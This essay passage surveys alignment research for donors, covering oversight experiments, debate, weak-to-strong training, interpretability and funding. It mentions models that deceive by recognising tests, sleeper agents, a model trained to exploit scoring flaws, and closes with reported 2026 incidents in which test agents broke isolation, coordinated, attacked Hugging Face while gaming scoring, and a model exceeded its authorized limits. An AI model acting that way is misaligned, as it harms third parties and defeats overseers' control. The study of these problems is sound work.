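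His evidence was that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and together they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. Cotra replied that little effort had gone into the problem for AI, so it could be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard, and that failed attempts might lead to the conceptual advance. The comparison with lawyers is also imperfect because people can wipe a chat model's memory and ask the same question again to see if the answer changes, which a client can't do with a lawyer.

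Another reader objected that checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. For example, a laboratory can test whether a proposed room-temperature superconductor works. This objection is strong for much of physics and chemistry, but weaker for biology and hardly applies to social policy, where the effects of a bad answer may take decades to appear.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that researchers who set out to build something useful would spend most of their time on engineering specific to their chosen task, such as health advice. He preferred that they work directly on getting models to give truthful answers. Cotra answered that usefulness was only a sign that the task was hard enough. She thought researchers who aimed at honesty would end up correcting errors that people can easily spot, and would never reach the cases where the model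 knows more than they do. Hubinger said he found her case more convincing after this, though he still feared a lot of useless product engineering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more positive about Cotra's proposal than she had expected. He objected that it worked on the model from outside, through training and feedback, when the underlying problem was that nobody knew where GPT-3's medical knowledge was or how to make the model apply it. Cotra added a note saying that she was interested in work on what models are "thinking" but was unsure how anyone would do it.

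### Models that criticize answers

A model can help its supervisors simply by pointing out what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize summaries. In one example, the text describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The model pointed out that the setting is a video game, which becomes clear only at the end of the text, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

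Labellers listed every flaw they could find in each summary. Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had hidden a flaw in them. Half of the labellers worked without help, and half saw up to eight critiques written by the model.

Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws. Unassisted labellers thought 46% of model-written summaries were fine, while assisted labellers thought only 22% were. The assisted labellers might have been accepting false criticisms, so the researchers asked the people who had hidden flaws in summaries to check the labellers' criticisms. Assisted labellers had found the hidden flaw in 45% of cases, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers, and the share of valid criticisms was about the same (71% and 73%). The method would have failed if help had not raised the detection rate, or had raised it only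 because labellers objected to everything.

This is a real improvement, but assisted labellers still missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it. Their task was also easier than supervising a system more capable than any human expert, because an ordinary person had planted each flaw and anyone could confirm it by reading the text closely. A superhuman system might make errors that no person could confirm, even after reading a description of them.

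Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but that the models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster with size. This trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as long addition.

A second comparison was less encouraging. The researchers measured how well a model can tell good answers from bad ones, and how well its written critiques show the difference. On summaries, the critiques did worse, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out, which a supervisor relying on those critiques would miss.

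### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment based on sandwiching. At Anthropic's expense, the researchers gave people a chat model with 52 billion parameters and let them question it however they liked.

One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional subjects. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a test about short stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story, so they had to ask the model about it. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

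| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone, so their supervision was useful even though they knew less than the model about many of the subjects.

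They explained how in their notes. On exam questions, they asked for individual facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer from the model wouldn't influence them early. Some asked about each option separately as true or false, and reset the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. They learned to trust it on historical facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked the passage up.

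The help also made people too sure of themselves. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. Even answers with the highest possible confidence in the combined vote were wrong 19% of the time. This would be a serious fault in a supervisor of dangerous systems, who has to know which answers still need checking.

The experiment was easier than real sandwiching in several ways. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could have taught them when to trust the model, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along. They could question the model but not retrain it. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded the best participant in each group, who had outscored the model without any help. Bowman and colleagues say they would not rely on this method for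 more capable systems.

Chat models can now answer such exam questions better than these participants did with help. Repeating the experiment would require much harder questions and experts who can mark them.

The assistant had also been trained to be helpful, so its errors were mostly unintentional. A supervisor may need a method that still works when the model argues for something false.

### Letting two sides argue

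Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the model that wins. The researchers hoped that the model defending a false answer would usually lose, because its opponent could point out where the argument goes wrong.

Before anyone trains models to do this, it makes sense to ask whether arguments help a judge at all. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this with human debaters in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue, with supporting quotations, for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one to questions about long stories. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

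The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. For about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. On these, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when they also saw the quotations for both sides, but was 71.7% when they saw the arguments as well. Many judges said they mistrusted the arguments, and some had stopped reading them.

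But neither writer had seen the other's argument, so nobody had rebutted the false ones. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of replies. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship, which wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters must be bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives undamaged. The other writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

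The replies did not make judges more accurate. With five minutes per judgment, 16 selected judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% with the first arguments, and 72.2% after the replies. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the pay so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no reliable effect.

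In both tests, judges did no better with the debaters' arguments than without them. But the tests were narrow. Judges could search the story, and good quotations may have left little for the arguments to add. Someone judging a superhuman system's plan for a power station would have no such text to search and might depend entirely on the arguments. Parrish and colleagues still think debate may help with highly technical questions.

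Later work with trained models is more favourable to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used language models trained to win as the debaters and another language model as the judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 56.7% after hearing a single model argue for one answer. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 73.5%.

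Most of this gain may come from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. When the judge read a separate case for each answer, with no replies, it was right on 62.0% of the hard questions and 82.2% of the easy ones. A second round of debate made the judge no more accurate, as in the human experiments. The 2024 results also don't contradict the earlier failure, because the nine-point gain is over a judge who hears only one persuader, while the human judges had done as well with no persuaders as with two.

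*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) claims that debate helps when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, which is the use of debate that matters most for alignment.

### Weak models training strong ones

Critiques, assistants and debates are all meant to improve the supervisor's judgment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor whose judgment stays poor. A model that can write complicated code probably already has the information needed to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to show the model which of its abilities to use, and even labels with many mistakes might be enough for that.

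The OpenAI team put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. This score is the ceiling.

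The measure of success is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

**gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)**

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor, mistakes included, scores 60% and recovers none of it.

On 22 language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. The team then changed the training to favour confident predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to keep its own answer when a label was wrong. This raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80% and brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance.

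The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Human feedback training relies on a reward model to make these predictions. None of the team's improvements worked on every kind of task, and they concluded that human feedback training will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

This experiment resembles the real problem in one important way, because the student is far more capable than its supervisor. In other ways it is probably easier. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the experiment could bring out behaviour the model had already learned. No such examples exist for tasks that no human can do. A small model's mistakes may also be hard for GPT-4 to imitate, whereas a future system will have seen human mistakes throughout its training text and might learn to predict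 what its supervisors would say instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues point out both differences. They also repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers during development, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tests out of this process.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, supports the cautious reading. It derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor and the training objective. A student can outperform its supervisor under certain assumptions, but the supervisor must be fairly accurate, and its confidence must roughly match how often it is right. Training the student too much on the supervisor's labels makes it adopt the supervisor's mistakes. Bowman's participants became overconfident when they used an assistant, so people may find the requirement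 about confidence hard to meet.

### From the best experts to no experts

Each of these experiments had an answer key, but researchers would not have one for a system more capable than all human experts. Cotra thought the step from these experiments to such a system might be smaller than it looks. She saw no particular reason why a method should stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better, if it had already let weak supervisors match stronger ones in many fields and at several levels of supervisor ability.

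Yudkowsky answered that a method can depend on conditions its inventors haven't noticed. It might work only while the model is too weak to understand its supervisors' psychology, or while training puts little pressure on the model to find answers that fool them. He wanted researchers to state such conditions whenever they reported a success.

Cotra's argument depends on a method that works at many levels, and no such method existed by the end of 2023. The OpenAI team came closest, testing models that spanned a ten-million-fold range of pre-training computing power, but their methods worked on some tasks and not on others. This gives donors a reason to fund more such experiments, but not yet to assume a large f. The experiments cost little compared with training a new model, and they would show whether a method stops working as the gap between supervisor and model widens, before anyone had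 to rely on it.

They would reveal much less about a system that behaves well in training because it has recognised that it is being trained. Cotra said she was very uncertain whether her proposal would help with this. She expected milder forms of this deception to appear first in weaker models, where researchers could provoke and study them. But a supervisor who sees only a model's answers cannot easily tell whether the model is choosing them to pass the test, which is why both Yudkowsky and Hubinger wanted more research on what happens inside the models.

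## Studying what happens inside the models

Suppose two models give the same good answers in every test their developers can think of. One has the goals its developers intended. The other has different goals but can recognise a test, and would behave badly outside one. The developers can't tell the models apart from their answers alone. But since the models would act differently in some situations, their computations must differ. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might reveal the difference, and the developers could then retrain the second model or refuse to release it.

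By the end of 2023, the research was far from this goal. Researchers were still working out how models do very simple things, mostly in models much smaller than GPT-3.

### Activations, neurons and attention heads

A language model turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers then recalculate one after another. These intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A *neuron* is a part of a layer that outputs one number for each piece of text. An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to the earlier pieces and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights.

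Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. If a model fails at a task when researchers remove one attention head, but not when they remove others, that head probably helps the model do the task.

### Heads that continue repeated patterns

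After the name "Dursleys" has appeared once in a story, a good model should predict "leys" the next time it reaches "Durs". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the pair of attention heads that makes this possible. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each piece of text to the next position. A head in a later layer, called an *induction head*, then finds the position whose preceding piece matches the current one, and makes the piece at that position more probable as the next piece. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model therefore predicts B after the next A. This works even on random sequences, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

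Olsson and her colleagues at Anthropic suspected that induction heads account for most of *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 models through training and compared their predictions of the 50th and 500th pieces of a text. Early in training, the models gave the right 500th piece a probability at most about 16% higher than they gave the right 50th piece. This advantage grew to about 50% within a short period, while induction heads were forming. Models with only one layer showed no such jump, and induction heads need two layers to form.

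Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team also intervened. They changed the design of a one-layer model so that it could form induction heads, and the jump appeared. They also removed heads from small models, and in those made only of attention heads, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

For large models the evidence was weaker. The largest had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3, and Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for models of that size. They did find heads in the largest model that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks, such as matching words between English, French and German. But they acknowledge that other mechanisms may have formed in the same period and contributed to the effect.

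*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported some of the missing experiments. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level at predicting the next item in artificial sequences, and made a model with 3 billion much worse at it. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence, but only for one artificial task in small models.

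### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

A sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, favours the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how the model does this, from input to output.

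They worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one head with its output for a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and checked whether the model's preference for "Mary" shrank. Repeating this led them to a *circuit*, a set of connected parts responsible for one behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry out a simple procedure:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
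2. Others use this to reduce the weight that later heads give to "John".
3. The last group of heads therefore gives most of its weight to "Mary" and copies that name to the output.

To check the explanation, the team kept the circuit and replaced every other head's output with an average. The gap between the model's scores for the right name and the other name was still 87% of its original size.

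The explanation was still incomplete. When the researchers removed the three heads that normally copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. In a harder test, they compared the effect of removing the same heads from the circuit alone and from the whole model. The effects should match if the circuit contains everything the model uses. They did match for heads chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging choices, they found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original gap.

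The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, an extra mention of Mary should cause errors. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time when the sentence "Mary had a good day" was inserted, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit, but the prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence than a plausible diagram.

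Their brief look at the next larger version of GPT-2 suggested that its heads behave in more complicated ways. Researchers still use GPT-2 small as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in that model, partly because new methods can be compared with an existing explanation.

### Locating a fact and changing it

GPT models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in the model such facts are. They ran the model normally, then ran it again with its representation of the subject scrambled so that it no longer gave the right answer, and restored activations from the normal run one at a time. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation probably carried the fact. The most important activations were in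 the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name.

The team then tried to change facts in those layers. Their method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which the subject is the key and what the model recalls about it is the value. It adjusts the parameters so that the key for the Space Needle leads to, say, Paris. The edits also changed the model's answers to differently worded questions, without changing its answers about other subjects. On a standard benchmark, ROME did about as well as other ways of editing a model.

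*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a different type of language model, cites work by Hase and colleagues showing that the places identified by tracing are not necessarily the best ones to edit. If changing a layer where tracing found nothing can make a model say "Paris", then a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model normally keeps the fact.

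### Finding truth without labels

A model trained to imitate people or to please them may give a false answer even when its activations contain the information needed for a true one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract the true answer directly from the activations. They assumed nobody could tell them which answers were right, as would be true of a model that knows more than any expert.

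They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then looked for a *direction*, a weighted sum of the activations, which they converted into a number between 0 and 1 for each statement. If the number measures truth, the two values should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method therefore picks the direction that makes this sum as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

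**(value for yes + value for no − 1)² + (smaller of the two values)²**

The formula gives 0.01 for values of 0.9 and 0.1. It gives 0.25 for values of 0.5 and 0.5, so it penalises a direction that always produces values near 0.5. It gives 1.45 when both statements get 0.9, which is a contradiction.

This method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also remained accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers. The second result is more interesting to anyone worried about deception, because it shows that a model's activations can reveal information missing from its output.

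But many features other than truth also satisfy the formula. For example, a direction could assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two values would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the fit would be perfect, although the direction would only detect whether the question mentions an animal. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition in this way. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind seemed to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was not always knowledge.

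This is a serious problem for the intended use. In a model trained on human writing, a prominent feature might represent what most people would say. On questions people can answer, that would usually match the truth, so the method would pass every test researchers could give it. It would then fail on the questions they needed it for, which are the ones people can't answer.

### Splitting neurons into readable features

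Reading neurons one by one doesn't work either. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 are both active for Korean, and neurons 1 and 3 for citations, we can't tell the two apart from neuron 1 alone, but we can from the pairs.

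Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, searched for such combinations with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of patterns, called features. Its training minimises

**reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the features used**

The first term keeps the rewritten activations close to the originals. The second penalizes active features so that only a few are active at a time, and λ balances the two. If λ is too small, the features may be as mixed as the neurons, and if it is too large, the rewritten activations lose information.

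The researchers applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*. Many responded to a single recognisable thing, such as legal language. This was an advance over neurons that respond to both citations and Korean. But the model had only one layer, so it could not even form induction heads. A list of readable features also does not show what the model does with them.

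### The case against, and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses for new AI safety researchers in France, set out the sceptical view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that for nearly every goal interpretability is meant to serve, some other method works better. For example, Olsson's team could see the jump in in-context learning just by measuring predictions. He also expected that if a company discovered its model was deceptive, it would do so mainly by prompting the model.

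He thought it was infeasible to detect deception by examining a model's internals. The diagram in *Interpretability in the Wild* takes hours to understand, and it explains only why a tiny model ranks "Mary" above "John", not why those two names are the candidates. He also quoted Evan Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception while researchers inspect it, just as a factory cleaning robot makes no plans for a jungle but might still act if placed in one.

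Segerie separately objected to listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun, and a model needs some representation of lying to understand a detective novel. He preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people could read their plans. He also thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, though someone who ran that round replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering.

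The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Segerie replied that this argument proves too much. He has a point, since the argument would justify almost any basic research and gives a donor no way to choose. But Ngo also argued more specifically that interpretability is the best available way to understand how these systems work. He agreed that too many junior researchers were doing it.

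Hubinger's reply is more damaging. Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception by looking inside a model, but Hubinger thinks the alternatives are even harder. A model can deceive its supervisors without writing the deception down in readable form, so reading its plans may not reveal it. Hubinger also expects good safety tests to need interpretability.

Some sceptics go further than Segerie and claim that a model could hide deception so well that no inspection would distinguish it from harmless noise. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that this is possible in principle, but argues that trained systems have a special structure and are unlikely to hide deception that well.

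Another commenter on the post usefully proposed judging success by whether researchers could explain randomly chosen parts of a model reasonably well, even with a great deal of labour. If they could, the ambitious version of the programme would look much closer. Researchers choose which parts to explain, yet their explanations typically reproduce so little of the model's performance that a much smaller model would do better.

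### Larger models since 2023

Segerie later reviewed his post and withdrew some of it. Sparse autoencoders had worked far better than he expected, and he thought he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding models. But he still couldn't name a case outside toy models where detailed reverse engineering beat more ordinary methods at a practical task. He also noted that an autoencoder might reproduce only 65% of the variation in a model's activations, and dangerous behaviour could depend on the rest.

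He was impressed by an Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. A simple *probe*, which measures a model's activations along a single direction, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. This is close to the kind of result a donor would hope to fund. He still wanted to know whether the probe would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful.

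OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes even closer to the case of two models that pass the same tests. One reply to Segerie's post cites its result as proof that his verdict on deception is out of date. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a version of it that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. Neither showed misalignment on the main behavioural test, but a feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in the altered version. That higher activity was a warning sign absent from the model's answers, though it doesn't prove that the model would do anything harmful.

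In March 2025 Anthropic also published a study tracing computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that customers were using at the time. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step towards "Austin". When it wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes became active before it began the line. This was a large advance on the one-layer model studied less than two years earlier, but the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

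Google DeepMind had a more disappointing result in the same month. Its interpretability team tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, and found that simple probes trained on labelled examples did better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This supports Segerie's claim that a simpler method usually works better, although the probes also read the model's activations. The probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests, but nobody has a collection of real cases in which a capable model secretly planned to deceive its developers.

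## Who paid for the research, and whether grants add to what companies spend

Companies did most of the alignment research described so far and paid for it with their investors' money. This is a problem for donors because it suggests that companies would do much of the work without grants, and therefore that the additional share, a, is small.

### Who did the work of 2020–2023

| Group | Main results | Who paid |
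|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Human feedback training for summaries and instructions; models that criticize answers; formulas for over-optimization; weak models training strong ones | Mostly investors |
| Anthropic | An assistant trained to be helpful and harmless; written principles; tests for flattery; the first sandwiching experiment; induction heads; sparse autoencoders | Investors |
| Google DeepMind | Proof that unlabelled searches for truth can find other features instead | Google |
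| Redwood Research | The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small | Donors |
| Alignment Research Center | Theory about getting a model to report what it knows; early tests for dangerous abilities | Donors |
| Universities | TruthfulQA; debates between people; editing facts in a model; finding truth without labels | A mix of public money and donors |

These groups overlap. An OpenAI researcher co-wrote TruthfulQA, and Redwood's team worked with academics at Berkeley. Universities also rely on the same donors as the non-profits. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, McAleese (2023) suggests that Open Philanthropy and similar funders pay for most academic safety groups. One such group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, received $11 million over five years.

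Redwood shows how much a grant-funded group can cost. By July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's page on the organisation. Open Philanthropy then recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months, and $5.3 million more in 2023. These grants total almost $27 million. Redwood had other projects besides its diagram of how a small model completes a sentence about Mary and John; the diagram alone would be a small result for that much money. It is now better known for later projects, such as methods for keeping an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

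### Money and people in 2023

McAleese estimated the field's money by adding up entries in grant databases:

| Source | Estimate for AI safety |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million (2022) |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million (February to August 2022) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million (2022) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million (2022) |
| Companies | $32 million a year |
| Universities, without the funds above | $11 million (2023) |
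| Individual donors | about $2 million a year |

If the funds that were still operating after 2022 gave the same amount again, the field had about $130 million in 2023, a quarter of it from companies. Some of this went to work on governance, so alignment research received less.

The company figure is the weakest. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team (10–40 people at Anthropic, 5–20 each at OpenAI and DeepMind), multiplied it by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. This approximates what the teams would cost as charities. It leaves out much of the computing power they use, which is where a company's costs differ most from a charity's. McAleese calls the estimate conservative. His estimates for universities run from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related work one counts.

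Estimates of how many people work in the field are no more certain. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400, three quarters of them in technical research. He made three estimates of the number of technical researchers, with a geometric mean of 312: 196 from a database of organisations, 580 from a method that counts a share of academic computer science, and 267 from McAleese's figures. His range for the whole field was 200 to 1,000. He spent only about two days on the work because he thought a better number wouldn't change anyone's decision.

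McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists 277 technical researchers by employer. Of these, 65 worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or the London start-up Conjecture. The largest group, about 80, were independent researchers, students and others outside the listed organisations.

Companies employed roughly a quarter of the researchers and supplied roughly a quarter of the money, yet they produced well over half of the results in the table above. This is partly because the table is weighted towards experiments on large models, which few people outside the companies could run. Donors were also paying for theory and for training newcomers, neither of which produces a famous paper quickly. Even so, most of the field's visible progress up to 2023 came from company researchers rather than from grant-funded work.

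### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit and later became a company. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. In return, Karnofsky joined its board, where he and one other member took charge of overseeing its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group working only on safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

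The money itself probably added little research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that OpenAI had significant other funding. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their first experiment with human feedback only about three months after the grant, so they had almost certainly started without it. An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among donors, disputes that the grant helped bring OpenAI into existence. According to the commenter, Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, was inviting Open Philanthropy to take part and would not have minded a refusal.

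The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. The same commenter recalls Karnofsky encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but says it is difficult to establish what any board member changes. To count InstructGPT as a result of this grant, a donor has to believe that OpenAI would have neglected the work without Karnofsky on the board, even though Christiano and Amodei were already at the company and cared about it.

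### What happened when a donor disappeared

The FTX Future Fund gives better evidence about how much grants add to what companies spend, because its grantees suddenly lost its support. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, started paying for the fund in February 2022 and went bankrupt that November. By August, the fund had become the second-largest donor to AI safety that year.

FTX's collapse had little effect on the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that it had spent little of its grant, set the rest aside, and had other supporters "happy to fill our funding gap". It later returned the grant, less its expenses, to the bankruptcy estate. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million for ARC in the same month that FTX collapsed, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022). So almost none of the FTX grant added to what ARC would have spent on research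 anyway.

ARC also pointed out that others were worse off because they had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. One commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 post, recalls that FTX had low standards and funded people whom others had overlooked because they lacked connections or wrote bad proposals. Some of those projects were good, but others deserved no funding. After FTX collapsed, the remaining funds were swamped with applications, and grants became harder for everyone to get.

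The value of a donation therefore depended heavily on who received it, because well-known groups could replace the money in weeks and unknown researchers often couldn't replace it at all. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, was an obvious choice in 2023 for donors who wanted a large share of their money to fund additional work. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants over 16 months, averaging about $37,000. By September the fund had a funding shortfall of $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023).

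### Would companies do it anyway?

A chat model that ignores instructions or makes things up is hard to sell. A company that wants customers has to fix these faults, and it has the models, engineers and computing power to do so. Critics of alignment grants add that companies will probably spend more on alignment as their systems become more capable, because mistakes will do more damage. A mistake by a system that only writes text annoys a customer, but one by a system that runs the customer's software unsupervised for a day may cost millions. McAleese, who wants more funding for the field, also expected in 2022 that AI's commercial value would keep the companies paying for safety research.

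Human feedback training supports the argument that companies will fund some alignment research without donors persuading them. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a product people would pay for.

The usual reply is that companies have a commercial reason to fix only the faults customers notice in current products. A model that only seems honest brings in as much revenue as one that is honest. Some faults, such as flattery, may increase sales. If some failures appear only in systems more capable than their supervisors, a company has no commercial reason to study them until it has built such a system, which may be too late. A company also bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so its own interest justifies less safety work than the public interest does.

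This reply is right about motives but doesn't fit well with the research that companies funded. OpenAI paid for experiments on supervising models smarter than their supervisors, a problem none of its customers had in 2023. Anthropic analyzed a one-layer model that had no commercial use. Researchers at these companies worried about the same future systems as the donors, and their employers let them work on those concerns.

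It is unclear how long an AI company will let its employees work on alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is just over 1% of what it has in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. If a company drops long-range research because its priorities change, an outside group with its own money can carry on.

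### The events of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

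In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. It did so because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

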